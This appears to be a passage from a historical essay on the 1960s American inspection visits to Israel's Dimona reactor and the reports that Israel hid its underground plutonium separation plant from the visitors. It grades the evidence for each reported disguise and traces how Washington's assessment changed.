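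Some of the team's reasons for confidence were weak. The team thought diversion was less likely because French technicians, who knew the site well, had stayed until the end of 1965. But a French company had designed the underground plant. The team was also reassured that American government agencies were paying for some of the research at Dimona through other Israeli institutes, though this didn't help it find out what happened to the fuel.

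The Israelis said they were asking France to take the used fuel slugs as soon as possible, because they feared that Egypt might bomb the pool. To track the fuel, the Americans suggested sending someone to watch the loading, and de-Shalit agreed to discuss it with Eshkol. A year later he said that the Israelis had not asked the French whether they would accept a witness. By then the pool held 9.58 tonnes of used fuel, up from 1.66 in 1966. Tulipman blamed safety regulations in both countries for the delay. According to Cohen and Burr, Israel never returned any used fuel to France.

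The 1966 team also instructed that if the reactor was still running at low efficiency a year later, the next team should demand "very concrete evidence" of the reason. Under this test, a low efficiency figure would be suspicious and a higher one reassuring, but either figure would come from the same Israeli records.

### A busier reactor in 1967

In November 1966, Washington asked for the next visit. Eshkol promised in January 1967 to send an invitation within a few weeks, but by late February he had still not set a date. Rusk told Barbour to tell Eshkol that the American government was "frankly disturbed" (Rusk, 1967, *Rusk Concerned About Israel's Nuclear Capability*). The team toured Dimona on 22 April. Six weeks earlier, a State Department intelligence report had passed on a claim by Israeli sources, quoted by Burr and Cohen, that the reactor was running "at full capacity".

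According to the records the team saw, the reactor's output was about 29 per cent of the maximum. It had run on about 32 per cent of the days, so it must have run at close to full power on those days. The team explained that the reactor's schedule depended mainly on the experiments. Its preliminary report contains none of the "very concrete evidence" that earlier teams had wanted.

The Atomic Energy Commission report on the 1967 visit instead describes Dimona's growing role in Israeli science. Fifteen Dimona scientists lectured at the new university in Beersheba, 26 vocational school students were training at the site, and a catalogue offered radioisotopes from the country's nuclear centres. All of this may have been true, but it didn't rule out plutonium production, since a reactor can produce isotopes and plutonium at the same time and its scientists can teach regardless of what happens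 to the fuel.

The team agreed unanimously that it had no evidence from which "to conclude or to suspect" that Israel was producing material for weapons. It said flatly that Dimona had no reprocessing plant. It based this mainly on the lack of a suitable laboratory for highly radioactive samples, its beliefs about the waste, and the Israelis' statements. The Israelis repeated that they would not build such a plant and denied that Saint-Gobain was designing one.

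Israel's account of the waste changed between 1966 and 1967. In 1966 Tulipman said that the three tanks buried under 12 metres of earth would never hold liquid waste, because a bomb or sabotage could spread it. In 1967 the team thought that at least one was "probably" in use for the concentrated remains of slightly radioactive water, and that none held highly radioactive waste. A sample of the liquid could have settled the matter, because reprocessing waste contains most of the fuel's fission products.

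The team called its conclusions "comforting" but warned that Israel could divert the plutonium for as long as the used fuel stayed in the country. It estimated that in 12 to 18 months Israel could build a plant able to process 50 to 100 tonnes of fuel a year, several times what the reactor needed. The team still wanted visits every six months, at least until the American embassy had a more open relationship with Dimona's staff.

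### Six kilograms or 0.6

The warning about diversion included an estimate that the 9.58 tonnes of fuel in the pool held about 5.1 kilograms of plutonium. For the 7.81 tonnes in the reactor, the searchable text of the report gives "about 6 kgs", which is probably an error for 0.6.

The reactor's declared output since startup was about 6,300 MWd, enough to make about 6 kilograms of plutonium in total. The pool held 5.1 kilograms of that, which left only about one kilogram for the fuel in the reactor. The pool had also gained a full load of slugs since the previous visit, so the reactor must have been running on mostly new fuel. Making 6 kilograms in that fuel would have taken about 230 days at full power, but the records for the entire period between the visits showed the equivalent of about 112.

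The lower figure gives a total of 5.7 kilograms, which is close to what the declared output implies. If the team meant 6 kilograms in the reactor, its estimate would have contradicted the operating records, and the team would surely have commented on that.

### The refused smears

The team asked to take smears at Dimona when it met its hosts on 20 April. De-Shalit consulted someone else and refused on the morning of the tour. He said the original agreement ruled out sampling, but the terms Staebler and Croach recorded in 1961 did not mention it.

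A smear could have found contamination too slight for anyone to notice. Reprocessing plants handle plutonium in solution and as powder, and tiny amounts can escape on shoes and clothing or through the ventilation. A laboratory can identify plutonium from the radiation it gives off and, with enough material, measure the proportions of its isotopes. A higher share of plutonium-240 means the fuel had a higher burnup. Plutonium-241 slowly decays into americium, so the amount of americium shows roughly how long ago someone purified the plutonium. In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency used smears to show that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted.

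The Israelis would have had an innocent explanation for some plutonium traces at Dimona. In 1966 they were using about 50 grams of the plutonium that France had supplied in 1963, so a positive smear from the plutonium laboratory would have proved nothing by itself. But plutonium purified in 1966 could not have come from the French supply, and traces in other buildings would also have been hard to explain.

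A laundry was one place to look for traces of plutonium. The National Security Archive says the Israelis described the building above the underground plant as a laundry. The 1965 team had walked quickly through a laundry that washed the site's protective clothing and was running at a fifth to a third of its capacity. It isn't clear whether this was the same building, but plutonium workers' clothing might have left traces in any laundry that handled it.

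Smears might still have found nothing. The Israelis could have washed the underground workers' clothing separately and cleaned the places visitors were likely to go. The two days between the request and the tour would have been enough time to scrub a few rooms. A clean result from a few surfaces would have been only weak evidence that there was no reprocessing plant.

Eshkol had objected from the beginning to anything that looked like an inspection, so he might have refused samples even if Dimona had nothing to hide. But the team had asked for the one test that might have detected plutonium even if they never found the reprocessing plant. They recorded the refusal in their notes on policy discussions and left it out of their conclusions.

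Another possible test did not require access to the buildings. Dissolving used fuel releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is hard to trap. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin suggest that inspectors could look for it today to verify that Dimona is no longer separating plutonium.

### The first devices

Cohen and Burr write that Israel began producing weapons-grade plutonium in 1966 and secretly assembled its first two or three nuclear devices just before the Six-Day War began on 5 June 1967. The plutonium cores came from Dimona, but the devices were assembled elsewhere in Israel. The plan was to set off a device as a demonstration if the country's existence was in grave danger. The public learned of it only in 2017, from the posthumous testimony of one of the people involved.

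The American team had left about six weeks before the war began. If its account of the pool was right, the plutonium for the devices cannot have come from the fuel there. At 46 kilograms a day, the rate needed to reprocess two reactor loads a year, the underground plant would have taken about seven months to process those 9.58 tonnes. Israel must have irradiated other fuel earlier, or replaced recorded fuel with something else. Slugs irradiated only briefly would also have glowed in the pool.

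Albright assumes 3 to 5 kilograms of plutonium per weapon, so two or three devices would have needed 6 to 15 kilograms in total. The undeclared operation calculated above could have produced about 13 kilograms by April 1967, but some of that would still have been in the reactor or in fuel irradiated too recently to reprocess. So two devices were feasible at 26 MW. Three would probably have required small plutonium cores or a reactor running above its declared power.

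If the historians are right about the devices, the Israelis misled the 1967 team about at least 6 kilograms of plutonium. That is as much as the reactor should have made in its entire life, according to the records.

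## The reported false control room and walled-off lifts

Most of what outsiders know about Dimona's plutonium separation plant comes from Mordechai Vanunu, who started work at Dimona in August 1977, spent much of the next eight years inside the plant, and had photographs. The stories about how Israel disguised the plant for American visitors come mainly from the journalist Seymour Hersh, in *The Samson Option* (1991). Hersh did not name his sources for the disguises, so the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence for the plant.

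### What Vanunu described

Dimona's staff called the plant Machon 2 ("machon" is Hebrew for "institute") or just the Tunnel. According to Hersh, who saw some of the notes from Vanunu's newspaper interviews, only about 150 of the site's 2,700 employees worked there, and each needed a special pass. In 1985 Vanunu smuggled in a camera during a night shift, wandered round for about forty minutes without anyone stopping him, and took 57 photographs.

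Hounam (1986) broke the story in *Revealed*, on the front page of the London *Sunday Times* on 5 October. The newspaper's reporters had questioned Vanunu for four weeks. They asked Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons establishment, to look for scientific mistakes in Vanunu's account, and Barnaby was convinced by it. Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer, was also convinced after studying the photographs and a transcript. Israel would not comment on the evidence but confirmed that Vanunu had worked at Dimona. Its agents had already lured him from London to Rome, and an Israeli court later sentenced him to eighteen years in prison.

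Hersh described the building above the plant as two storeys high, windowless, and 80 by 200 feet. It was a few hundred feet from the reactor and contained a canteen, showers, a few offices, some storage space and an air filtration plant. Its walls were thick, which would not have looked odd so close to a reactor. Hounam called the building "little used", which is hard to reconcile with a canteen and showers unless they were mainly for the people working below.

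The plant had six levels and went down about 80 feet. A production hall took up the first four levels, where staff dissolved used fuel and separated the plutonium by remote control. The control room had an observation area that technicians called Golda's Balcony, after Golda Meir, who visited often once she became prime minister in 1969. On level five, other workers shaped the plutonium into bomb parts inside sealed boxes filled with argon. Vanunu was not allowed onto that level, but he got a key.

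He also remembered the plant's standard flow, which was 20.9 litres of dissolved fuel an hour, with 450 grams of uranium in each litre. That is about 226 kilograms of uranium a day. The plant worked for 34 weeks of the year, so it could process about 54 tonnes a year, more than three times the two reactor loads a year that Israel would have needed to reprocess in the 1960s. At that flow it would have yielded about 21 kilograms of plutonium a year. Hounam printed 40 kilograms, which matches Vanunu's separate statement that the plant produced 1.2 kilograms a week. Some American experts thought the weekly figure was for peak output.

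Vanunu arrived eight years after the last American visit. Israel may have enlarged the plant by then, and it added a unit for making tritium in 1984, while he was there. He could describe what Israel had hidden, but he had not seen Dimona's staff hide it from the Americans. Anything he knew about the visits must have come from older colleagues.

### What French and Israeli sources confirm

A week after Hounam's story, the *Sunday Times* published an interview with Francis Perrin, who had headed France's atomic energy authority throughout the project. According to Cohen and Burr, Perrin acknowledged that Dimona was originally designed as a complete weapons complex, with a reactor to make plutonium and a large underground plant to extract it. His statement confirms that the plant existed and was underground, but the six levels and the depth of 80 feet still come from Vanunu. Cohen and Burr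 don't quote Perrin on any measures to mislead visitors.

The best Israeli evidence is the record of a meeting on 6 September 1963, which Cohen published in 1998. At the meeting, Eshkol told ministers that the Americans might discover the plant. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, he saw that discovery would reveal Israel's military aims and show that he had lied to the American president.

The record does not depend on Vanunu or Hersh. A government with that fear had strong reason to disguise the site, but Cohen and Burr quote nothing from the meeting about how it meant to do so.

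Cohen and Burr went further in 2025, writing that Israel had camouflaged other parts of Dimona to give "a credible but false picture of the reactor and its use". They cite no Israeli document for this, and in their 2021 article they had attributed the deception operation to Hersh. Cohen has spent decades interviewing people from the Israeli program and may know more than he can publish, but readers can't treat the 2025 article as independent confirmation of the disguises.

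### The control room

Hersh writes that Israel built a false control room at Dimona from plans the French supplied. Its panels and computer-driven instruments simulated a 24 MW reactor in full operation, while the real reactor ran at much higher power. Technicians rehearsed there before the Americans came, and during the visit a few engineers hid nearby to make sure nothing went wrong.

Hersh does not say who told him this. The notes at the back of his book list interviews with Culler, the Oak Ridge chemist who joined the visits in 1965, and with Abe Feinberg, an American fundraiser close to Ben-Gurion, but Hersh does not link either man to the description of the room. Feinberg said the Israelis had given Kennedy "a scam job". He had warned them that Kennedy was insisting on an inspection, but he does not claim to have seen the room. Cohen and Burr attribute the story to "anonymous Israeli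 sources". It is unclear whether any of those sources had worked in the room or had only heard about it.

Marvin Miller sounded much more certain in 1994, when he and Cohen interviewed Edwin Kintner, the engineer from the last two teams. In the transcript that he and Cohen published, Miller calls the false control room "well documented" and says that Israeli sources had confirmed it. He may have had evidence besides Hersh's book, since the editors cut parts of the transcript to protect confidential sources. But 27 years later Cohen, who had been on the call, cited only Hersh for the control room.

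Culler first heard of the false control room from Hersh. He seemed surprised but not shocked, and said that controls can appear to run a machine when they don't, and that reactor operators around the world trained on simulators. His remarks make the story technically believable but don't confirm it. Dimona may also have had an ordinary training simulator that people later remembered as a trick.

Several details in Hersh's account conflict with the records of the visits. He writes that Culler led the first inspection in 1962 and that the Americans spent "days" at Dimona, but the 1962 visitors were Staebler and Haycock, who stayed for about 45 minutes. The reactor did not start up until December 1963, so nobody could have shown them a convincing picture of it at full power. Hersh also writes that the Israelis kept the Americans away from the reactor core partly because they feared the visitors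 would notice how much heavy water it used. But the Americans had known since 1961 that it was a heavy-water reactor, and one of the two scientists they sent that year was a heavy-water specialist. Keeping visitors out of the core was not suspicious either, since nobody can enter the core of a running reactor.

These mistakes don't make the whole story false. A source remembering events from 25 years earlier could easily have confused one visit with another, and the story fits January 1965 fairly well. That was Culler's first recorded visit, and the Israelis told his team that the reactor had been running at its full 26 MW since 7 December.

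Why Israel would have needed a false control room is less clear. The Americans came for one day a year, so the operators could have turned the reactor down to its declared power that morning and shown them the real instruments. They would have needed a false logbook for the rest of the year with or without a false control room.

The real control room might still have held clues. Dials made for a more powerful reactor would have had scales that went too high, and paper charts might have recorded the previous weeks. In 1964 the Israelis told the U.S. inspection team that the reactor could not use all three of its cooling circuits at once. The team accepted that this might be true but thought that fairly simple changes to the core and fuel would allow it. If the operators had already made those changes, the real instruments might also have shown all three circuits at work.

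The need for a false control room would also have varied from year to year. The Israelis told the 1966 team that the reactor had mostly run at 2 to 8 MW, so a panel showing full power would have contradicted them. Kintner remembered the reactor as shut down during his visits, so there would have been almost no activity to simulate then.

Hounam reported a different disguise for the reactor's power. Describing the reactor in 1986, he wrote that Israel had expanded it to perhaps 150 MW and that "an ingenious cooling system disguises the output". Vanunu said that a new cooling unit was installed while he worked at Dimona, so that unit can't have fooled the visitors of the 1960s.

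### The interpreter

One of Hersh's anonymous sources, a former Israeli official, said that he himself had interpreted for the Americans and was "part of the cover-up team". When an engineer began to say too much, he would tell the man in conversational Hebrew, with some swearing, not to answer the question, and the Americans thought he was translating.

This is better evidence than the control-room story because the source took part in what he described, though he is still a single anonymous source. It also fits the way the visits worked, since an interpreter could have stopped an awkward answer, like the one Lavi gave about uranium in 1964, before any American heard it.

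The trick depended on no American understanding Hebrew, and Hersh says that none did. Kintner remembered that a man from Oak Ridge who came with his team was "an excellent translator", but he did not say from which language. If it was Hebrew, the trick would have been very risky on that visit.

### The lifts and the plaster

Hersh writes that lifts led down to the plant from the top floor of the building above it, and that the Israelis "routinely bricked over" them before foreign visitors came in. He gives no source. The claim may have come from the unpublished notes of Vanunu's interviews, in which case Vanunu had probably heard it at work. It may also have been in circulation before Hersh's book. No named person has publicly said that they built or saw one of these walls.

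Hersh adds apparent confirmation from an American, Culler, who he says noted in his official reports that his team had seen freshly plastered and painted walls "inside Dimona". Hersh does not say that the walls were in the building above the plant, or that Culler thought they were hiding anything. In 1994 Miller retold this to Kintner as though Culler's team had gone into that building and seen fresh plaster apparently covering the lifts. The plaster may well have covered them, but Miller inferred this from what Hersh had suggested.

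The reports give it little support. Culler was on the 1965 team and, according to a note to the Kintner transcript, led the teams of 1966 to 1968. The 1965 report that Brown forwarded to Congress doesn't mention fresh plaster in its findings, conclusions or day-by-day account of the trip. Cohen and Burr, who have published the declassified reports and looked in them for signs of deception, don't cite such a remark from any of them. Culler may have made it in a report that is still secret, such as the full 1967 report or the 1968 one. Or he may have made it to Hersh, who interviewed him in 1989 and telephoned him afterwards.

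Kintner's memory counts against it. He said he and Culler wrote their report together, locked in a room at the American embassy in Rome with a secretary cleared for secret work. He did not remember any wording of that kind, though he acknowledged that he could have forgotten it. Hersh also says Culler wrote a report during a stopover in Rome, so Kintner was probably right about how they wrote it.

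Even if Culler did see fresh plaster, it would have been weak evidence that lifts had been walled off. Dimona was new, and builders were still finishing some of its laboratories in 1964. Its managers would also naturally have had walls painted before important guests arrived.

The best argument for some kind of false wall does not depend on Hersh. The plant existed by 1966 and must have had an entrance. The 1966 team wrote that it had visited almost all the buildings on the site, including every one it picked at random. It therefore probably walked through the building above the plant, but it saw no way down. Dimona's staff must have hidden the entrance somehow or steered the visitors past it. A brick wall would have been enough, but so would a row of cupboards or a locked door with a dull label.

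Bricking up the lifts would also have cut off the people below, unless the plant had another way in, such as stairs or a second shaft. Without one, its managers would have had to shut the plant down or leave it unattended while the wall stood, which is possible for a day or two. Hersh doesn't discuss this problem.

Israelis had hidden a factory underground before. According to Hersh, in 1946 the Haganah, the Jewish underground army, set up a kibbutz next to a British military base near Tel Aviv and dug out a bullet factory beneath it in 27 days. After a shift underground, the workers muddied their shoes and sat under sunlamps to look like farmers. British soldiers used the kibbutz's laundry and bakery for two years without suspecting anything. This earlier deception makes the report of bricked-up lifts at Dimona seem less far-fetched, though it doesn't prove it.

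Later writers have often repeated the story without the doubts. Bunk's *How Israel Deceived the United States About Its Nuclear Weapons Program*, on a popular history website, states as fact that the Israelis "built fake walls around the elevators". It also puts the plant beneath the reactor, whereas Hersh puts it under a separate building.

### Which building was it?

The decontamination and filtration building is an obvious candidate for the building above the underground plant. It stood beside the reactor and had filtration equipment and storage space, both of which appear in Hersh's description. Several American teams entered it because it contained the room meant for the small pilot reprocessing plant. That room was full of crates in 1964. If this was the building Hersh described, the teams were above a large reprocessing plant when they inspected the room.

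No source says that Hersh's building was the filtration building. Hersh's building also had a canteen, showers and offices, and it stood a few hundred feet from the reactor. Miller put the distance at perhaps a hundred yards, while the filtration building was right next to the reactor. A site with a reactor, hot cells and a plutonium laboratory would have needed air filters in more than one place. The National Security Archive says that the Israelis passed the building off as a laundry, which does not sound like a place for decontaminating equipment, although a laundry might well have had showers.

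Comparing site plans might settle the question. The American teams brought back their own plans in 1961 and 1964, and Miller told Kintner that the *Sunday Times* had printed a drawing of the site with the plant marked. Cohen and Burr do not say which building on the American plans stood above the plant, so the teams' descriptions of the filtration building can't be used to test the story of the lifts.

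### Kintner's objections

Kintner was in his seventies when Cohen and Miller telephoned him in January 1994, and he had not read Hersh's book or heard of Vanunu. He first answered "Bullshit" when Miller told him that the reprocessing plant had already been running at the time of Kintner's visit.

He had good reasons. The site's director, probably Tulipman, had driven the Americans wherever they asked to go. When they came to a locked warehouse, he sent someone for the key. One evening Kintner and his colleague George Pleat climbed 50 or 60 feet down a ladder into a tank for radioactive liquid with a Geiger counter. They found some radioactivity, but not the kind that reprocessing would have left. In the storage pool they counted the used fuel and judged how long it had been in the reactor from its blue glow, called Cherenkov radiation. Kintner thought the fuel contained enough plutonium for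 one or two weapons. When Miller brought up the false control room, Kintner replied that "you can't concoct false Cherenkov radiation".

Kintner was right about the glow, but it proved only that there was used fuel in the pool. It didn't show how much other fuel had already been moved elsewhere. The tank he climbed into also proved little. According to Vanunu, the waste from reprocessing went to a treatment plant in another building, Machon 4, so Kintner may have checked the wrong tank.

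Kintner also argued that a reprocessing plant would be too big to hide. He compared it to the American one at Hanford, which he remembered as about 1,000 feet long, 300 wide and 200 high. By his figures, the Hanford plant had nearly fifty times the volume of the one Hersh describes. Israel had only one reactor to serve and could manage with a much smaller plant, but Kintner was picturing a huge one and may have looked for signs of that.

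He also doubted that Israel could have dug such a hole without the CIA noticing. Before the trip, CIA officers had shown him satellite photographs of Dimona, which he remembered as sharp enough to count the roof tiles. Miller answered that the CIA might not have told the team everything it knew. Kintner found this hard to believe and said that if it was true, the country was "in serious trouble". Culler had made a similar complaint to Hersh after learning that American photo interpreters had suspected as early as 1960 that the digging was for a reprocessing plant.

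#### The film of the fuel

The most puzzling part of Kintner's testimony is a film the Israelis showed his team on its second visit. In the film, many trucks carried casks of used fuel to a port, where workers loaded them onto a French ship. The Americans asked the CIA whether such a ship had unloaded its cargo in France, and the CIA said it had.

This contradicts Cohen and Burr, who write that Israel never returned any used fuel to France. They don't mention the film or the ship. Kintner may have misremembered the CIA's answer, the ship may have carried something else, or Cohen and Burr may be wrong about the fuel. Kintner conceded that the film could have been "fictitious", and his interviewers did not pursue the point.

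If the film of used fuel leaving for France was staged, it was a better disguise than a false control room. In April 1967 the pool held 9.58 tonnes of used fuel. Once Israel started sending that fuel to the underground plant, the next visitors would have wanted to know where it had gone, and the film would have given them an answer. Kintner did not believe in the disguises, but he may have been the only named American to describe one he saw himself.

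#### How good his memory was

Documents contradict Kintner on several other points. He remembered a team of five or six people, but the cables list three. Washington had tried to add a fourth, Alfred Perry, in June 1969 but dropped him when Israel objected. Kintner was also sure that Dimona was in full operation during his visit, with people at work in the laboratories. According to Cohen, State Department papers show that Israel insisted on holding the 1969 visit on a Saturday, the sabbath. The Israelis may have brought in extra staff for the day, as they did in 1964. If so, Kintner could have seen busy laboratories and assumed it was a weekday.

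On other points Kintner was more accurate than his interviewers. Cohen thought Kintner had led the 1969 team, but Kintner denied it, and the notes to the transcript name Pleat as the leader. Kintner also remembered a dinner at the home of the physicist Amos de-Shalit and being upset when de-Shalit died soon afterwards, which is consistent with de-Shalit's death in 1969.

Kintner is most believable when he describes how freely he moved around the site, because the 1966 team wrote much the same thing at the time. His testimony makes it less likely that the Israelis closed off a wing or hurried him past a door, since he would probably have remembered that. But it can't rule out a good disguise, which would have left him with the same memories. By the end of the call he accepted that it could have been done, but thought "it is a miracle if it was".

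### Grading the evidence

In the table below, "documented" claims are backed by a record or photograph from the time, or by a statement from a named official who was in a position to know. "Well supported" claims are backed by a named witness whose account experts have checked, or by a strong inference from documented facts. "Reported only" claims depend on anonymous or second-hand sources, or on one person's memory.

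| Grade | Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | Israel had a reprocessing plant underground at Dimona | Vanunu's photographs; Perrin's statement |
| Documented | Eshkol feared that American scientists would find it | Record of the meeting on 6 September 1963 |
| Documented | Crates blocked the view of the room meant for the pilot plant | The 1964 team's report; nobody has shown that the crates were there to hide anything |
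| Well supported | The plant had six levels and lay under an ordinary-looking building | Vanunu's account, which weapons scientists checked |
| Well supported | Dimona's staff hid the way down, by whatever means | The 1966 team visited almost every building and saw no entrance |
| Reported only | An interpreter told engineers in Hebrew not to answer | One anonymous participant, quoted by Hersh |
| Reported only | A false control room showed a reactor of lower power | Hersh's anonymous Israeli sources; Miller's unnamed ones |
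| Reported only | Workers bricked up the lifts before visits | Hersh, who gives no source |
| Reported only | Culler noted fresh plaster in his reports | Hersh; Kintner did not remember it |
| Reported only | The film of fuel leaving for France was staged | An inference from Kintner's memory and Cohen and Burr's statement that no fuel went back |

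## What Washington knew and how the visits ended

More than five months before the first American scientists toured Dimona, an American intelligence committee wrote that the site would include a plant for separating plutonium. Early in 1967, Israeli sources told the American embassy that the plant was finished or nearly finished. The scientists who visited that April still concluded that no such plant existed. Two years later, senior officials thought Israel might already have a bomb, and the White House stopped the visits.

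### The report of December 1960

The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, a group of nuclear specialists from across the American government, issued a secret report called "Israeli Plutonium Production" on 2 December 1960. The committee wrote that Israel was building a large reactor near Beersheba and a "plutonium separation plant". Burr and Cohen know of no other American intelligence report that stated this outright.

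The committee did not explain how it knew. Gomberg had told officials in Washington the day before that Israeli scientists expected to work with gram quantities of plutonium, but a small laboratory could have supplied that much. Hersh writes that by 1960 the CIA's photo interpreters thought the digging at Dimona was for a reprocessing plant and had tried to measure how much earth the builders were removing. The committee may have relied on the interpreters, or it may have reasoned that a country building a reactor to make plutonium would also need a way to extract it.

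Six days later, the CIA issued a more cautious estimate. The agency accepted that the site might have several purposes, including research and electricity, and judged that making plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose". From 1961 until at least 1967, American estimates treated a separation plant as something Israel had not yet decided to build.

Cohen and Burr call this change a mystery, unless later analysts did not know about the committee's finding because so few people had seen it. Another possibility is that analysts remembered the committee's report but assumed it meant the small pilot reprocessing plant, plans for which Staebler and Croach had brought back from Dimona in 1961. When the Israelis postponed that plant, the committee's warning would have seemed out of date. No known document shows anyone reasoning this way, but it would explain the change without anyone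 having hidden the report.

### The warning of 1967

In February 1967 the embassy in Tel Aviv sent Washington claims from Israeli sources that Israel had finished a separation plant at Dimona or was about to, that the reactor had been running at full capacity, and that Israel could have a nuclear weapon in six to eight weeks. A separate report, whose origin the American government still withholds, gave the plant's capacity as 250 kilograms of fuel a day but not its location.

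Hughes (1967), the State Department's intelligence chief, assessed the claims in *Nuclear Developments*, which he wrote for Rodger Davies of the Near East bureau on 9 March. He said his office could "neither prove nor disprove" that Israel had a separation plant. Nobody had offered physical evidence or a first-hand account, but he considered the claims plausible and wrote that "we cannot lightly dismiss them".

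His analysts thought Dimona was the logical place for a plant, since Israel would not have to move highly radioactive fuel far. One of the scientists who visited in 1966 had estimated that Israel could install a small plant there in 12 to 18 months with no construction visible from outside. Such a plant might handle 100 kilograms of fuel a day, enough for one or two bombs a year. The analysts did not believe Israel could have hidden a plant for 250 kilograms a day at Dimona as the site stood in April 1966.

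The 250-kilogram figure that the analysts found hard to believe may have been close to the truth. The flow rate that Vanunu remembered from his years in the underground plant works out at about 226 kilograms of uranium a day. He started work there a decade later, and Israel may have enlarged the plant by then, so the match could be a coincidence. But if the earlier figure came from someone who knew the design, the analysts doubted a good source because they considered only what could fit in the buildings above ground.

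They also assumed that any reprocessing plant must be new. The 1966 team had seen no separation equipment and had found the waste treatment plant too lightly shielded for reprocessing waste. Hughes wrote that these observations were no longer reliable because Israel could in theory have installed equipment and added shielding since then. He did not suggest that the team might have missed something already there.

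Hughes also cautioned that running the reactor at full power would produce the most weapons-grade plutonium only if Israel changed the fuel often, and the sources had not said how often the operators did so. But he thought Israel had a reasonable chance of doing this undetected as long as nobody knew where the Argentine uranium was.

Hughes doubted that Israel could have a weapon within two months, because he expected designing a warhead to take about two years. But he allowed that Israel might assemble a few untested devices, and according to Cohen and Burr, it did so about three months later. On weaker grounds, he was also reassured that Bergmann, who favoured nuclear weapons, had resigned from Israel's Atomic Energy Commission. The commission had also grown from three members to fourteen, and Hughes thought Eshkol was unlikely to share a secret bomb program with so many people. But as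 Hughes himself pointed out, a much smaller group might have been making the decisions about nuclear weapons.

Some of the information apparently came from the Committee for Nuclear Disarmament, a group made up mainly of Israeli professors who had campaigned against an Israeli bomb since 1961. Hughes considered its members biased and outside the government's inner circle. He still wanted American officials to cultivate them, because they might have colleagues or relatives at Dimona.

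Other officials were less worried. According to a note in the official American record, reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library, the Near East bureau had decided in February to view the reports "with reservations" until it had a fuller assessment. Barbour, the ambassador in Tel Aviv, wrote to Davies on the same day as Hughes, calling this caution "well placed".

Hughes believed that only another visit to Dimona could settle the question, and he wanted one without delay. The team went six weeks later and reported that there was no reprocessing plant. Hughes had left the question open, so Washington was arguably worse informed after the visit than before it. At the end of the year, a State Department paper for President Johnson's meeting with Eshkol concluded that Israel had not started a program to make a nuclear weapon.

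### What the teams heard before they left

Washington passed some of its suspicions to the visitors. Davies told the 1965 team the rumours about secret construction and the Argentine uranium. Nobody knows whether the 1967 team saw Hughes's assessment. That team asked to take smears and asked by name about Saint-Gobain, the French company that had designed the underground plant. Someone may have given the team a lead, or it may just have thought of an obvious French firm.

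Culler complained to Hersh that nobody had told him what the CIA's photo interpreters had concluded. A team that knew about a large excavation could have asked to see what was in it. Kintner told Cohen and Miller that he had spent several days with the CIA before his visits without learning that other Americans had been to Dimona.

An agency can have a good reason for telling inspectors less than it knows, because their questions may reveal to the host what the agency has learned and sometimes how it learned it. But the visitors assumed their briefings were complete, so they gave too much weight to having found nothing.

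### The visits of 1968 and 1969

Much less is public about the last two visits than about the earlier ones, because neither team's report has been released. Kintner and Pleat went both times, with Culler in 1968 and Nicholson in 1969. Their cover story was that they were technical experts advising Israel on its scientific programs, so they also toured universities and spent a whole day at the Soreq reactor centre, as long as they spent at Dimona. Kintner thought that few people at Dimona besides the director knew the visits' real purpose. He recalled that the teams saw no sign of reprocessing on either visit.

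Israel insisted on a Saturday for the July 1969 visit and refused a fourth team member. This time the scientists complained that the Israelis had "restricted" the visit and that the team could not make a "full examination", according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006). Barbour asked Golda Meir, prime minister since March, for another visit but did not get one.

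The complaint doesn't fit Kintner's memory of going wherever he liked. He may have been remembering 1968, when Culler led the team, or he may have forgotten the restrictions of 1969. The complaint dates from within weeks of the 1969 visit, so it is the better evidence for that year.

On 13 August the Atomic Energy Commission discussed the visit with the State Department. According to the memorandum of that meeting, the team members believed their government was "not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort" and did not feel authorised to ask "directly pertinent questions". Earlier teams had mostly blamed their difficulties on lack of time or on the Israelis, but the 1969 team also blamed Washington.

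Two weeks earlier, Israel's ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, had praised the visits in a conversation with American officials. He said that no other American ally had such an arrangement and that it gave Washington "a close look at what Israel is doing in the nuclear field". The embassy's cable about the restricted visit is dated two days after that conversation.

### How Washington changed its mind

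By then American officials had largely stopped believing that Israel had no weapons program. The table draws on documents described by the National Security Archive, in Cohen and Burr's *Israel crosses the threshold* (2006), and in Burr and Cohen's *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* (2014).

| Date | Who | What they thought |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 1967 | State Department briefing paper | Israel had not started a weapons program |
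| 15 October 1968 | Parker Hart, State Department | Israel had taken steps that would greatly shorten the time it needed to build a weapon |
| 15 February 1969 | Paul Warnke, Defense Department | Israel might already have nuclear weapons or be very close |
| 3 April 1969 | Joseph Sisco, State Department | Israeli technicians had a "green light" to prepare a bomb they could finish at short notice |
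| 19 September 1969 | State Department paper, with the CIA's agreement | Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb" |

None of the known reasons for this change came from the visits. Cohen and Burr list Israel's uranium purchases, including a large shipment diverted from Belgium in 1968, its work on a ballistic missile, and reports of nuclear-related air exercises. The Pentagon also worried that Israel was trying to buy fast computers for weapons work. In November 1968 Warnke told Rabin that the United States had learned "facts" that came as a "surprise and shock", which the U.S. government still withholds.

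The September 1969 paper also said Israel could produce "weapons grade uranium", but Dimona produced plutonium. The phrase may have been a slip, or it may mean that some officials had become convinced that Israel had the bomb without knowing about the plant that supplied the plutonium for it.

Warnke and Rabin had been negotiating the sale of F-4 Phantom jets. Israel had promised not to be the first country to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Warnke took this to mean that Israel would not possess them, while Rabin argued that a weapon was not introduced until a country had tested and announced it. Warnke later told Cohen that Rabin's definition had made him realise that Israel already had the bomb. President Johnson told Warnke not to press the point, and the sale went ahead with each government keeping its own definition.

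### The Nixon-Meir understanding

Nixon took office in January 1969, and in April his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ordered a secret study of what to do about Israel's program. He left out the Atomic Energy Commission, although it ran the visits. So when the commission's team went to Dimona in 1969, officials in Washington were discussing intelligence about Israel's weapons without the commission.

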